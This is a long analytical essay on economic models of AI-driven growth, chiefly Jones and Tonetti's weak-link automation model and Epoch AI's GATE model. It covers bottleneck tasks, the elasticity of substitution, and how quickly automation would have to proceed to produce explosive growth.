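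Very little of the gap between the two estimates concerns bottlenecks. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices, meaning his figures for how many tasks AI would affect and how much it would save. Bottlenecks matter only indirectly, because a task that AI cannot do profitably may later become a bottleneck. Both estimates concern AI as it was in 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

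In *What AI means for growth and jobs*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel also reject modest forecasts and distinguish AI's effect on the production of goods and services from its effect on the production of ideas. A calculation based on cost savings covers only the effect on goods and services. Aghion had earlier co-written the chapter on how bottlenecks limit AI's effect on growth, so he evidently sees no conflict between taking bottlenecks seriously and expecting sizeable gains. But even 0.7 points a year is far from explosive growth.

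### If machines never do the last 5%

Jones and Tonetti also consider a long run in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but never take over the other 5%, which might include teaching kindergarten or caring for a patient with dementia at night. Output then rises by a factor of $20^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3, 20 at σ = 0.5 and 8,000 at σ = 0.75. These factors are up to 20 times as large if displaced workers move into the remaining tasks.

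That rise is a level effect, so once it is complete, output per worker grows only as fast as people get better at the last 5% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year. They chose this figure by introspection, asking how much better a graduate today would be than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, and concluding that the difference is probably small. The economy would therefore end up much richer but growing more slowly than it does now. Workers would receive nearly all of the income, because everything machines did would be almost free.

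Growth could still be explosive on the way there, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's one-time surge. If no workers move, the rise in output could sustain 30% growth for about five years at σ = 0.3, eleven years at σ = 0.5 and 34 years at σ = 0.75. Arguing that growth will never reach 30% also requires a low σ or automation slow enough to spread the gain over decades, and Jones and Tonetti's simulations have both.

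The Gradient argues that obstacles to AI are stronger together than apart, because AI has to transform every essential sector and every step of invention. If ten tasks were essential and each had an independent 90% chance of being automated, the chance of automating all ten would be only 35%. But these chances are surely not independent. AI that could learn any job as well as a person would overcome most of the obstacles at once, while a failure in robotics, for example, could leave many tasks unautomated. The argument is therefore strong against AI that masters one skill at a time but much weaker against fully general AI.

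### Weak links in research

Aghion and colleagues also apply the weak-link model to research, on which the case for an explosion depends heavily. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines do half of the steps in research. Once machines are plentiful, the pace of research depends on the steps people still do. Researchers can put twice as much effort into each of these, and only half as many steps limit progress, so the effect is the same as having four times as many researchers.

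If φ is −2, as Bloom and his co-authors estimate, quadrupling research effort eventually makes technology 59% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returns to its old rate. Automating half of research would be a large benefit, but the feedback would still depend on human researchers and would not become explosive.

The Gradient describes a laboratory where AI summarises papers instantly but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes. It quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project that nobody may leave until everyone has finished. Clancy concludes that partial automation brings no acceleration. His conclusion is correct for the long-run growth rate if machines do a fixed set of steps. But if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining steps each year, Aghion and colleagues find that growth is permanently higher.

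Research could also stay difficult after full automation. Ideas get harder to find partly because each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier. AI might escape this problem because it could absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can. Ideas may also get harder to find because people make the easiest discoveries first, which would affect AI too. Estimates of $r$ based on human research combine both effects, so AI researchers might face somewhat milder diminishing returns than the usual figure of one third implies.

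Aghion and colleagues also argue that automating research could slow growth by weakening the incentive to invent. Suppose each invention replaces the previous one and requires a machine step followed by a human step. As the machine step becomes instantaneous, a successful inventor has almost no time to profit before a rival's product takes over. Firms then stop paying for the human step, and growth tapers off. The argument applies only while research needs people and relies on private profit, and governments could fund the human step instead.

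### Essential tasks that machines do slowly

Some bottlenecks might remain even if machines did everything. Aghion and colleagues estimate that computing speed has increased by a factor of about $10^{11}$ since the Second World War. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem, which limits how much work an engine can get from heat, leaves little room for further gains. If energy is essential and σ is below 1, slow progress in energy could hold back an economy with superhuman intelligence.

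Aghion and colleagues set out what this would mean for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. They separate productivity at cognitive tasks, $A_{cog}$, from productivity at physical tasks, $A_{phys}$, and consider

$$\dot A_{phys}=A_{cog}^{\gamma}\,F(K,L).$$

If γ is positive, greater intelligence speeds up physical technology, so an explosion in intelligence causes one in physical technology. If physical productivity instead has a fixed maximum, intelligence can grow without limit while output stays limited. The paper treats both outcomes as possible.

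Even a fixed limit on a technology's efficiency need not keep growth low, because a fully automated economy could build more power plants even if none became more efficient. Aghion and colleagues accept this and add that growth could accelerate if the slowest technologies improved somewhat. A physical bottleneck on explosive growth would therefore have to be something that machines could neither improve much nor quickly make more of.

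## Models in which bottlenecks are automated one after another

Someone can accept that many things limit growth and still expect it to explode. In a comment on *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, Magnus Vinding's essay setting out Models 1 and 2, one reader proposed "Model 2, but there's still explosive growth". On this view, machines overtake people gradually, at one task after another, but growth still explodes because higher output funds more AI, which produces more ideas, which raise output further.

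Vinding replied that Model 2 leaves room for much faster growth but makes an explosion considerably less likely, because it contains no single bottleneck whose removal would set one off. Machines have been overtaking people at calculating, lifting and manufacturing for decades, yet growth has fallen by almost half in that time. He asked why the next tasks should be different.

The reader agreed that the fall in growth was significant evidence against an explosion, but thought slower population growth could explain it. They also doubted that past trends in machines show what will happen once machines are better than people. For example, the growth rate of personal computers in 1975 would have been a poor guide to their later spread through offices. Vinding answered that such a jump requires the new technology to overtake the old one more or less at once. If machines improve task by task and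 firms build them at a matching pace, growth need not jump.

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines take over tasks one at a time and every task is essential. Growth in the model accelerates, and in some versions it becomes explosive, but this takes decades.

### How ideas, machines and output feed one another

The model ranks all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Three equations govern how quickly machines and people improve:

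$$\psi_k(i)=Q^{\theta_k}f(i),\qquad \psi_\ell=Q^{\theta_\ell},\qquad \dot Q=\bar q\,R^{\lambda}Q^{\phi}.$$

$Q$ is the stock of ideas and $R$ is spending on research. One machine does $\psi_k(i)$ units of task $i$, and one worker does $\psi_\ell$ units of any task. The function $f(i)$ falls as tasks get harder, so machines are good at tasks near 0 and poor at tasks near 1.

In version 0.4 of the draft, from March 2026, ideas start out growing by 1% a year. For American business as a whole, $\theta_k$ is 4.13 and $\theta_\ell$ is 0.5. Machines therefore improve by about 4% a year at every task, and people by 0.5%. Jones and Tonetti chose the gap to match their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people since 1950.

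Better machines lead to more automation because firms compare costs. Suppose a machine costs \$10 an hour and a worker costs \$30. A firm will switch to the machine once it does a third as much per hour as the worker. If wages rise to \$40, a quarter as much is enough. Growth therefore speeds up automation both by improving machines and by raising wages.

A firm gains nothing at first from replacing a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same for the task. The gain comes as the machine improves. If it improves by 4% a year and its price stays the same, the task costs half as much after 18 years, while a worker would have become only 9% better at it in that time.

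The extra output then increases investment in machines and research, because in the model 20% of output goes into new machines and a constant share into research. Research has the same steeply diminishing returns as before (λ = 1 and φ = −2). It uses ordinary output, so automating production automates research at the same pace. The model therefore leaves out the case where AI automates research well before it automates work in kindergartens and on building sites.

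The list of tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model never changes. Progress consists of new ways to do old tasks, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti avoided adding new tasks because, when all tasks are complements, one more essential task could easily reduce output. They also tried a version with new kinds of goods, which complicated the model but gave many of the same predictions.

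As long as capital's share of income is steady, growth in income per person is

$$g_y=g_\ell+\frac{x}{1-\sigma},$$

where $g_\ell$ is the rate at which people get better at their tasks and $x$ is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. (The equation leaves out changes in productivity that affect every task equally.) At σ = 0.3, the value in version 0.4, each percentage point of $x$ adds 1.43 points to growth.

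The effect is more than proportional, as it is in research, because automation frees workers for the remaining tasks and also leaves fewer tasks to limit output. If machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, output per person is 2.7 times as high once there are enough machines to keep capital's share where it was.

If population grows by 1% a year, explosive growth of 30% a year in output would require machines to take over roughly 20% of the remaining human tasks every year. In the business simulation, this rate starts at 1.7%. Gradual automation can therefore produce explosive growth, but only if it becomes more than ten times as fast as that starting rate.

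### Three ways automation could end

The value of $f(1)$, which describes how good machines are at the hardest task, determines how the process ends. If it is positive, machines can do the last task, though badly, and will eventually take it over once they improve enough or wages rise enough. If it is negative, machines can never do some group of tasks. If it is exactly zero, some human task always remains, but the fraction of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero.

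| Ending | Capital's share of income | Growth if machines improve as in business as a whole | Growth if machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over every task by some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes eventually | Explodes before 2060 |
| The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Stays at about 36% | Rises very slowly towards 19% per person | Explodes before 2060 |
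| People always do 3% of tasks | Falls to zero | Rises, then falls to a low rate | Rises, then falls to a low rate |

When machines do every task, σ is still 0.3, but no task becomes a bottleneck, because doubling the number of machines doubles the supply of every task. Since machines also keep improving, growth accelerates without limit.

In the scenario where the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero, growth can explode while workers continue to receive almost two thirds of all income. They do fewer tasks, but those tasks become more valuable, and wages rise along with output. A steady labour share of income therefore would not prove that growth had stayed normal.

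If people always do 3% of tasks, output has a ceiling, as in the earlier case with 5%. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if the share of tasks done by people fell from 19%, its level in 2023, to 3% and machines became infinitely productive, output per person would rise about 18-fold, before counting any improvement in the workers. That is enough for 11 years of growth at 30% a year. If people kept only 1% of tasks, the gain would be about 85-fold. In both cases, growth ends up at 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

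If machines improve as they do in business as a whole, all three endings give almost the same growth for the next 75 years, because the few tasks that distinguish them matter only near the end. An observer in 2080 might still be unable to tell from growth rates whether the economy was heading for infinite output or for 0.5% growth. Past data can't distinguish the endings either, because Jones and Tonetti can fit all three to the same history. They chose the three values of $f(1)$ to illustrate the possibilities.

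The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found two similar possible outcomes in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by complexity, and technology automates increasingly complex ones. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If there are always enough more complex tasks, people always have work and wages may rise forever. Jones and Tonetti list this paper among those that raise the possibility of explosive growth from automating the production of both goods and ideas. Its full-automation scenario, like theirs, avoids bottlenecks because machines can do every task, including the scarcest.

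*Data-Driven Automation*, a December 2025 manuscript by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, presents a model in which data drive automation. Like Jones and Tonetti, they extend the work of Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, in which automation and better machines have opposite effects on capital's share of income. If using machines produces the data needed to automate further tasks, this creates another feedback loop, which again may or may not be strong enough to overcome the bottleneck from the tasks that remain.

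### The strength of the loop

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a number they call Φ. It is the percentage by which income per person rises for each 1% rise in total output, once the extra output has paid for research, research has improved machines, and better machines have taken over more tasks.

Suppose the population grows by 1%. Total output rises by 1%, which pays for more research and machines and raises income per person by Φ percent. That increase also adds to total output, so it pays for another round, which adds Φ² percent, and so on. Altogether, output rises by

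$$1+\Phi+\Phi^2+\Phi^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\Phi}\ \text{percent}.$$

If Φ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the sum is finite. With a population growing at rate $n$, income per person in the long run grows at

$$g_y=\frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}.$$

If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and growth accelerates without limit even if the population is constant. If Φ equals 1, growth is steady with a constant population and explosive with a growing one.

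| Φ | Long-run growth per person, population growing 1% a year | Long-run growth per person, population growing 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 9.5% |
| 0.97 | 32% | 16% |
| Above 1 | Accelerates without limit | Accelerates without limit |

Output becomes infinite only if Φ reaches the threshold of 1, but a Φ of about 0.967 is enough for growth of 30% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. But if the population stopped growing, long-run growth would fall to zero for any Φ below 1.

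The formula for Φ, in the ending where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, is

$$\Phi=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_\ell+\frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_k\right),$$

where $s_K$ is capital's long-run share of income. The first factor is the returns to research, $r$, which is one third here. The terms in brackets measure how much ideas help people and machines. Machines count for more when capital's share is higher, partly because extra output buys more machines, which raise output again.

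For business as a whole, version 0.4 gives a capital share of 0.36. The formula then gives $\tfrac13(0.5+0.56\times4.13)$, or about 0.94, while the draft reports 0.95. For the computer industry, $\theta_k$ is 9.96 and the reported Φ is 2.06.

The margin below 1 in the business case is thinner than the errors in the inputs. A simpler approximation in the draft replaces the formula with quantities that economists can estimate:

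$$\Phi\approx\frac{g_\ell+x_0/(1-\sigma)}{3\%},$$

where $x_0$ is the initial automation rate and 3% is initial growth in total output. Putting in different values gives the following results.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Φ at σ = 0.2 | Φ at σ = 0.3 | Φ at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 1.7% (business as a whole) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 2.5% | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.83 |
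| 4% (computer industry) | 1.83 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

At σ = 0.3, raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.75% is enough to reach the threshold. Jones and Tonetti obtained the 1.7% by asking an AI tool to classify tasks, so the estimate could easily be off by 0.05 percentage points.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Version 0.4 gives capital's long-run share as $1/(\mu(1-\sigma))$, where μ, set at 3.46, describes how steeply machines' ability falls towards the hardest tasks. With σ at 0.3, the share is 0.41, not the published 0.36, and Φ would be about 1.13. With σ at 0.2, the share is 0.36, and *Weak links and limits to economic growth* reports a σ of 0.2 in the draft its author read in July 2026. Whichever figure is wrong, the claim that ordinary automation falls just short of an explosion is in doubt. In the computer case, Φ is well above 1 either way.

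### How long the acceleration takes

Whether Φ is above or below 1 makes little difference for several decades. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, version 0.3, Φ was above 1 in the central case, and income by 2060 was 19% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In March, with Φ at 0.95, the gain was 13%. The newest figures, from slides that Jones presented in May 2026, are gains of 4% by 2040, 15% by 2060 and 38% by 2080, with annual growth rising from 2.0% to about 3% later in the century.

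Some of that small acceleration has little to do with automation. Version 0.4 includes a drag on productivity of 0.6% a year, from causes outside the tasks themselves, to match past growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that this drag slowly fades, which alone could raise annual growth by up to 0.6 percentage points. They do not report how growth would change if the drag continued, so it is hard to tell how much of the acceleration comes from the loop.

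The faster simulation applies the computer industry's rate of progress to machines throughout the economy. Jones calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The table compares the two latest sets of results for the case where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

| | Version 0.4, March 2026 | Slides, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
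| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2050, compared with its earlier trend | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

Extrapolating the May figures would put growth above 30% in the late 2040s. In version 0.4, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Growth is faster in the later results even though, if the July blog post is right, σ is lower. A lower σ alone weakens the loop, so at least one other input must have changed.

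The simulation starts in 2020 with growth more than twice the usual 2% per person, as if the whole economy had already begun to improve like the computer industry. It is safer to treat 2020 as a stand-in for whatever year AI might bring about such a change. Counting from that year, growth would reach 13% after twenty years, and output would become infinite in less than forty.

Forty years is long for a loop this strong. If a single quantity fed back on itself with Φ at 2.06 and growth started at 4.2%, output would become infinite after

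$$\frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\times4.2\%}\approx23\ \text{years}.$$

Jones and Tonetti offer this only as a rough approximation, because their model has separate stocks of ideas and machines. They attribute the slow explosion to weak links.

These results partly support both sides of the exchange with Vinding. Growth can stay steady for a century while machines gradually take over tasks, and still explode later, so past steadiness is weaker evidence against an explosion than he suggests. But at the historical pace of automation, the model produces almost no noticeable change for decades, which is close to what he expects.

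### GATE and much faster automation

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, set out in *GATE* (2025), also has complementary tasks, but many of its simulations reach explosive growth within years.

The model has three parts. The first turns spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second uses effective compute to determine which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. The third combines human and digital workers with other capital to produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

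Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in their default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of the tasks people now do. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of them. The default bottlenecks, equivalent to a σ of about 0.61, are milder than those in Jones and Tonetti's model. But Potlogea and Ho say that much more severe bottlenecks typically do not prevent a large acceleration in the first five years.

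They consider the model's default timing, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, extremely unlikely. To see what might slow this growth, they added three frictions. In one, AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research and so invest too little. In another, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. In the third, workers who lose a task to AI cannot move to any other.

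With all three frictions in place, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still becomes explosive at around full automation. So in this model, as in Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case, complementary tasks reduce growth before full automation but do not prevent the explosion.

### Why the two models disagree

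The two models use different measures of automation. Jones and Tonetti include tasks that machines took over long ago, so their figure for 2023 is 81%. Epoch's figure covers only tasks that people still do. If the remaining human tasks are roughly the same in both models, 30% automation in Epoch's model is equivalent to a rise from 81% to about 87% in Jones and Tonetti's.

The main difference is how long this rise takes. It takes 21 years at the business rate of automating 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, and nine at the computer industry's 4%. Epoch's default simulation seems to complete the same rise within about two years of its start in 2025. At these speeds, the same amount of automation produces very different annual growth rates under the growth equation from Jones and Tonetti's model, ignoring any improvement in workers.

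| Time for machines to take over 30% of remaining tasks | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers cannot move | σ = 0.61, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 years | 2.5% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 9 years | 5.8% | 1.7% | 11% | 6.3% |
| 2 years | 29% | 7.9% | 57% | 32% |

These figures give an idea of how much each assumption matters, but they are not results from Epoch's model. The bottom row is probably too high because it assumes that investment in machines keeps pace. With workers free to move, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 a little less than doubles growth in the first two rows. Automating in two years instead of 21 multiplies growth by about twelve.

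The table may also explain why preventing workers from moving to the remaining tasks changed Epoch's results so little. In the fastest case, this restriction cuts growth from 29% to 8% when σ is 0.3, and from 57% to 32%, which is still explosive, when σ is 0.61. With a σ as low as Jones and Tonetti's, it might have changed Epoch's results more.

Automation this fast depends on investment. Jones and Tonetti fix spending on new machines at 20% of output, whatever the returns. The planner in Epoch's model can adjust investment in anticipation of full automation, and the best plan in 2025 is to spend \$25 trillion on AI, or 24% of world output. This is 50 times the \$500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers around the world earn about \$50 trillion a year, and AI that did all their work would capture much of this, so even enormous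 spending could be worthwhile if it brought full automation sooner.

High investment would not be enough without rapid improvement in the machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, so increasing the quantity of machines by 30% a year would take 87.5% of output. Most of the growth therefore has to come from better machines. In Epoch's model, the digital workforce grows through more chips, better chips and better algorithms. The last two increase the number of digital workers each dollar provides, so the workforce can grow much faster than the spending on it.

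Actual investment in AI in 2025 was far below \$25 trillion. Adding uncertainty and incomplete returns to research lowers the model's initial figure only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may fear regulation or taxes, or may be following convention, but they also admit that the model might be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the model makes automation too quick or too easy, especially since its authors reject its forecast for 2027.

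Critics note that Epoch's model leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology, the robots needed for manual work, and the market power that might keep AI expensive, all of which would slow growth. They also note that it omits productivity gains unrelated to AI and the possibility that AI improves its own software very rapidly without more hardware, either of which would raise growth. The model counts a task as automated when AI can do it, even if people still do it in practice.

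Potlogea and Ho reject only near-certainty in either direction, such as a probability below 1% or above 99% that growth exceeds 30% a year by the end of the century. Many sceptics would assign a probability higher than 1%, so they could accept this conclusion without changing their minds. However, the simulations make it harder to defend the common objection that complementary tasks alone rule out explosive growth.

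The models therefore differ mostly in how fast automation proceeds, and there is no direct evidence of its future speed behind either one. Jones and Tonetti extend the past rate, or apply the computer industry's past rate to everything else. The speed in Epoch's model depends on how much effective compute is assumed to be needed to automate all work. If automating 30% of the remaining tasks took five years, the growth equation with workers free to move would give growth of about 11% a year at σ = 0.3 and 20% at σ = 0.61. Both rates are far above any that rich countries have sustained, but they are not explosive.

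*Weak links and limits to economic growth* argues for fast automation and attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to robots. Its author expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas Jones's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. The argument rests largely on tests by the research organisation METR, in which AI systems complete increasingly long tasks, and on the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern as cognitive work. The author also argues that software no longer limits robots much and that the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary engineering. If this is wrong, people could still have to do many physical tasks for decades, even with very capable AI.

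The post also claims that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link. But it predicts that limits on energy will restrain growth after 2030, and how much an energy shortage would hold back output still depends on σ.

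## How easily one task can make up for another

Jones and Tonetti assume that σ across tasks is 0.3. They base this mainly on research on a different elasticity, the one between capital and labour, and did not estimate it from data on tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of research to argue that such a low value is probably wrong.

### Estimates for capital and labour

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how far firms shift towards machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Published estimates vary so much that several economists have pooled them. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run value for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87, rejecting the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 throughout. It also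 found that estimates differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about technological change.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but the paper argues that this is too high because journals favour some results, some studies compare countries, and some ignore how firms decide how much capital to use. It estimates that the average would be 0.3 without these problems. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) analysed 61 American industries from 1987 to 2021 and estimated a value of about 0.5.

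Almost all of these values are below 1, but it is hard to be more exact, because a change in technology can look like substitution. In a CES economy,

$$g_{K/L}=\sigma_{KL}\,g_{w/r}+(1-\sigma_{KL})\,g_{A_L/A_K},$$

where $\sigma_{KL}$ is the elasticity between capital and labour and each $g$ is a growth rate. The three rates are for capital per worker, for wages relative to the cost of capital, and for labour's productivity relative to capital's. In Young's data, the first rate is 1.7% a year and the second is 0.9%. Nobody observes the third directly, so many values of the elasticity fit.

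| Elasticity between capital and labour | Growth in labour's relative productivity that would fit the data |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0% a year |
| 0.5 | 2.5% a year |
| 0.8 | 4.9% a year |
| 1.9 | 0 |

A researcher has to assume something about technology to choose between the rows. Young assumes that shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated. He calls this assumption heroic and says every estimate from observational data needs some strong assumption.

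An elasticity below 1 also implies that capital's productivity has been falling, by 1.0% a year in American private business since 1950 according to Jones and Tonetti, even though machines have plainly improved. They attribute this to automation. As firms use machines for more tasks, they spread their capital more thinly. When tasks are complementary, this looks like a fall in capital's productivity even if each machine is getting better.

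### From capital and labour to tasks

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour can differ from the elasticity between tasks because firms can change which tasks machines do. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms can use more machines in the tasks that machines already do, and they can also give machines new tasks. How well one task makes up for another limits only the first response. *Tasks at Work* (2026) notes that task models allow richer patterns of substitution between capital and labour than older models did.

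In the earlier example, σ across tasks was 0.5, machines did half of all tasks, and there were two machines for each worker. Suppose the number of machines doubles. If an economist observed only wages, the cost of machines, and the numbers of workers and machines, the elasticity they measured would depend on how many tasks firms automated in response.

| Share of tasks done by machines afterwards | Capital's share of income | Measured elasticity between capital and labour |
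|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 20% | 0.5 |
| 55% | 27% | 0.7 |
| 58.6% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 62% | 40% | 1.7 |

Tasks are equally hard to substitute for one another in every row. In the extreme case, where machines do every task as well as people, capital and labour are perfect substitutes even if σ across tasks is close to zero.

For this reason, Jones and Tonetti treat the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper bound on σ. Erdil and Besiroglu instead apply the range of 0.45 to 0.87 directly to tasks, and suggest that values below one third are perhaps implausible. Jones and Tonetti's reading is better, but it does not establish that σ is 0.3, because an upper bound of 0.87 would also allow 0.8. If the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3, as Gechert and colleagues conclude, σ should be below 0.3.

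The distinction also matters for some evidence that seems to favour high substitutability. Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, found that in European countries information technology and intellectual property together have an elasticity of substitution with labour above 1, while traditional capital has one below 1. AI belongs to the first group. But computers have kept taking over new tasks, and this alone could produce an elasticity above 1, even if the remaining tasks became no easier to replace.

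Growth accounting gives a separate check on σ. When firms automate some tasks, workers concentrate on the others, and the higher σ is, the more this raises output per worker. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At σ = 0.5, this alone should have raised labour's productivity by 3.4% a year, but it rose by only 2.3%. Everything else that affects it, including how good people are at their tasks, must therefore have worsened by about 1% a year since 1950. At σ = 0.7, the decline would be more than 3% a year, which is hard to believe.

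This favours a low σ, but only if the estimated automation rate is right. If the true rate were half as high, even σ = 0.7 would imply a decline of only about 0.5% a year.

### Remote and on-site work

A newsletter article from Epoch AI compares tasks that people can do remotely on a computer with tasks that they must do in person. It uses the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a database of American occupations, and finds that about 34% could be done remotely. It then uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. About a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9% at the worst point, and part of that fall came from people leaving work. Fitting a CES function to the data gives an elasticity of 12.9.

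This estimate implies that on-site work is hardly a bottleneck, but the author warns that the estimate is not robust. He also offers another explanation, which seems more likely, that many office workers could have worked at home all along. An accountant who moves from an office to a kitchen table is doing the same task in a different place, so the move doesn't show whether more accounting can make up for less plumbing. The tasks that moved online were also the easiest to move, and government spending supported output during the same months.

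The article also uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers as a proxy, and takes a value of about 4 from a meta-analysis. But Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, collected 729 estimates from 76 studies and found an average of 1.9. After correcting for publication bias and measurement error, they put the value for the United States between 0.6 and 0.9.

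The difference matters a lot. If AI multiplies the supply of remote work by 1,000 and, as the article assumes, half of the displaced workers move to on-site tasks, its formula gives these results.

| Elasticity between remote and on-site work | Rise in output | Average growth if it takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 4% |
| 0.5 (the article's pessimistic case) | 1.9 times | 7% |
| 0.6 | 2.3 times | 9% |
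| 0.9 | 7.3 times | 22% |
| 10 (the article's optimistic case) | 300 times | 77% |

The author prefers the optimistic case. With the corrected values of 0.6 to 0.9, automating remote work would still produce faster growth than any rich country has sustained, but not explosive growth over ten years. Skilled work is only a rough proxy for remote work, though, because surgeons work in person and many call-centre workers could work from home.

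### Workers who move to the remaining tasks

At low values of σ, the effect of automation depends heavily on what displaced workers do next. Suppose all tasks are equally important and workers start by doing one unit of each. Machines then become infinitely productive at a share β of them. In the CES formula, the terms for these tasks disappear, leaving

$$Y=\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}X,$$

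where $X$ is the amount that people do of each remaining task. If displaced workers do not move, $X$ stays at 1, and this is the earlier ceiling formula with β in place of $s$. If they all move, the whole workforce spreads over a share $1-\beta$ of the tasks. $X$ becomes $1/(1-\beta)$, and the rise in output is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

At σ = 0.3, the exponent is 0.43 if nobody moves and 1.43 if everyone does. Growth of 30% a year multiplies output by 13.8 over ten years. Solving each formula for β gives the share of human tasks that machines would have to take over in that time.

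| σ | Share needed if displaced workers do not move | Share needed if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 99.9999% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 54% |
| 0.87 | 32% | 29% |

These percentages are arithmetic from the two formulas, not published estimates or forecasts. They also describe a level effect.

At σ = 0.3, output could grow explosively for a decade while people still did about one task in six, but only if everyone whose tasks were automated moved to the remaining ones. If nobody moved, people could keep only about one task in 450 for the same growth. Near σ = 1, whether people move makes much less difference.

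Most real cases would fall between full movement of displaced workers and none. *GATE* models only those two extremes, to keep the analysis simple. With 84% of tasks automated and σ at 0.3, output rises 2.2-fold if no displaced workers move, 7.9-fold if half of them do and 13.7-fold if they all do. Spread over ten years, these increases amount to growth of about 8%, 23% and 30% a year.

Workers would have a strong reason to move. In this example, the remaining tasks would pay almost 14 times the old wage, and that pay would not fall as more workers joined, because output is proportional to the amount of work in those tasks. But if the remaining tasks were nursing, plumbing and childcare, most of the workforce would have to retrain within ten years, and the formula assumes that the newcomers would all be as good at the work as the people already doing it.

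The formula's other strong assumption, that machines are infinitely productive at automated tasks, matters less. If machines supplied 100 times as much of each automated task as people had, output would still rise 13.7-fold. If they supplied only ten times as much, output would rise 8.9-fold.

The one-time surge that Erdil and Besiroglu describe also depends more on workers moving to the remaining tasks than on the elasticity they chose. In their example, with 90% of tasks automated and σ = 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it would still rise 27-fold, and even at σ = 0 it would rise tenfold, because ten times as many people would be doing each remaining task. If nobody moved, output would rise tenfold at σ = 0.5, 2.7-fold at 0.3 and not at all at 0.

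### Research aimed at the bottlenecks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task at the same rate. Coey objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that firms would have strong incentives to direct research at the bottleneck tasks.

These incentives would grow as the bottlenecks tightened. A 1% improvement in a task raises output by roughly that task's share of spending. In the earlier example with two tasks and σ = 0.5, once the first task is 100 times as plentiful as the second, improving the first by 1% adds 0.01% to output and the same improvement in the second adds 0.99%, so anyone funding research would choose the second.

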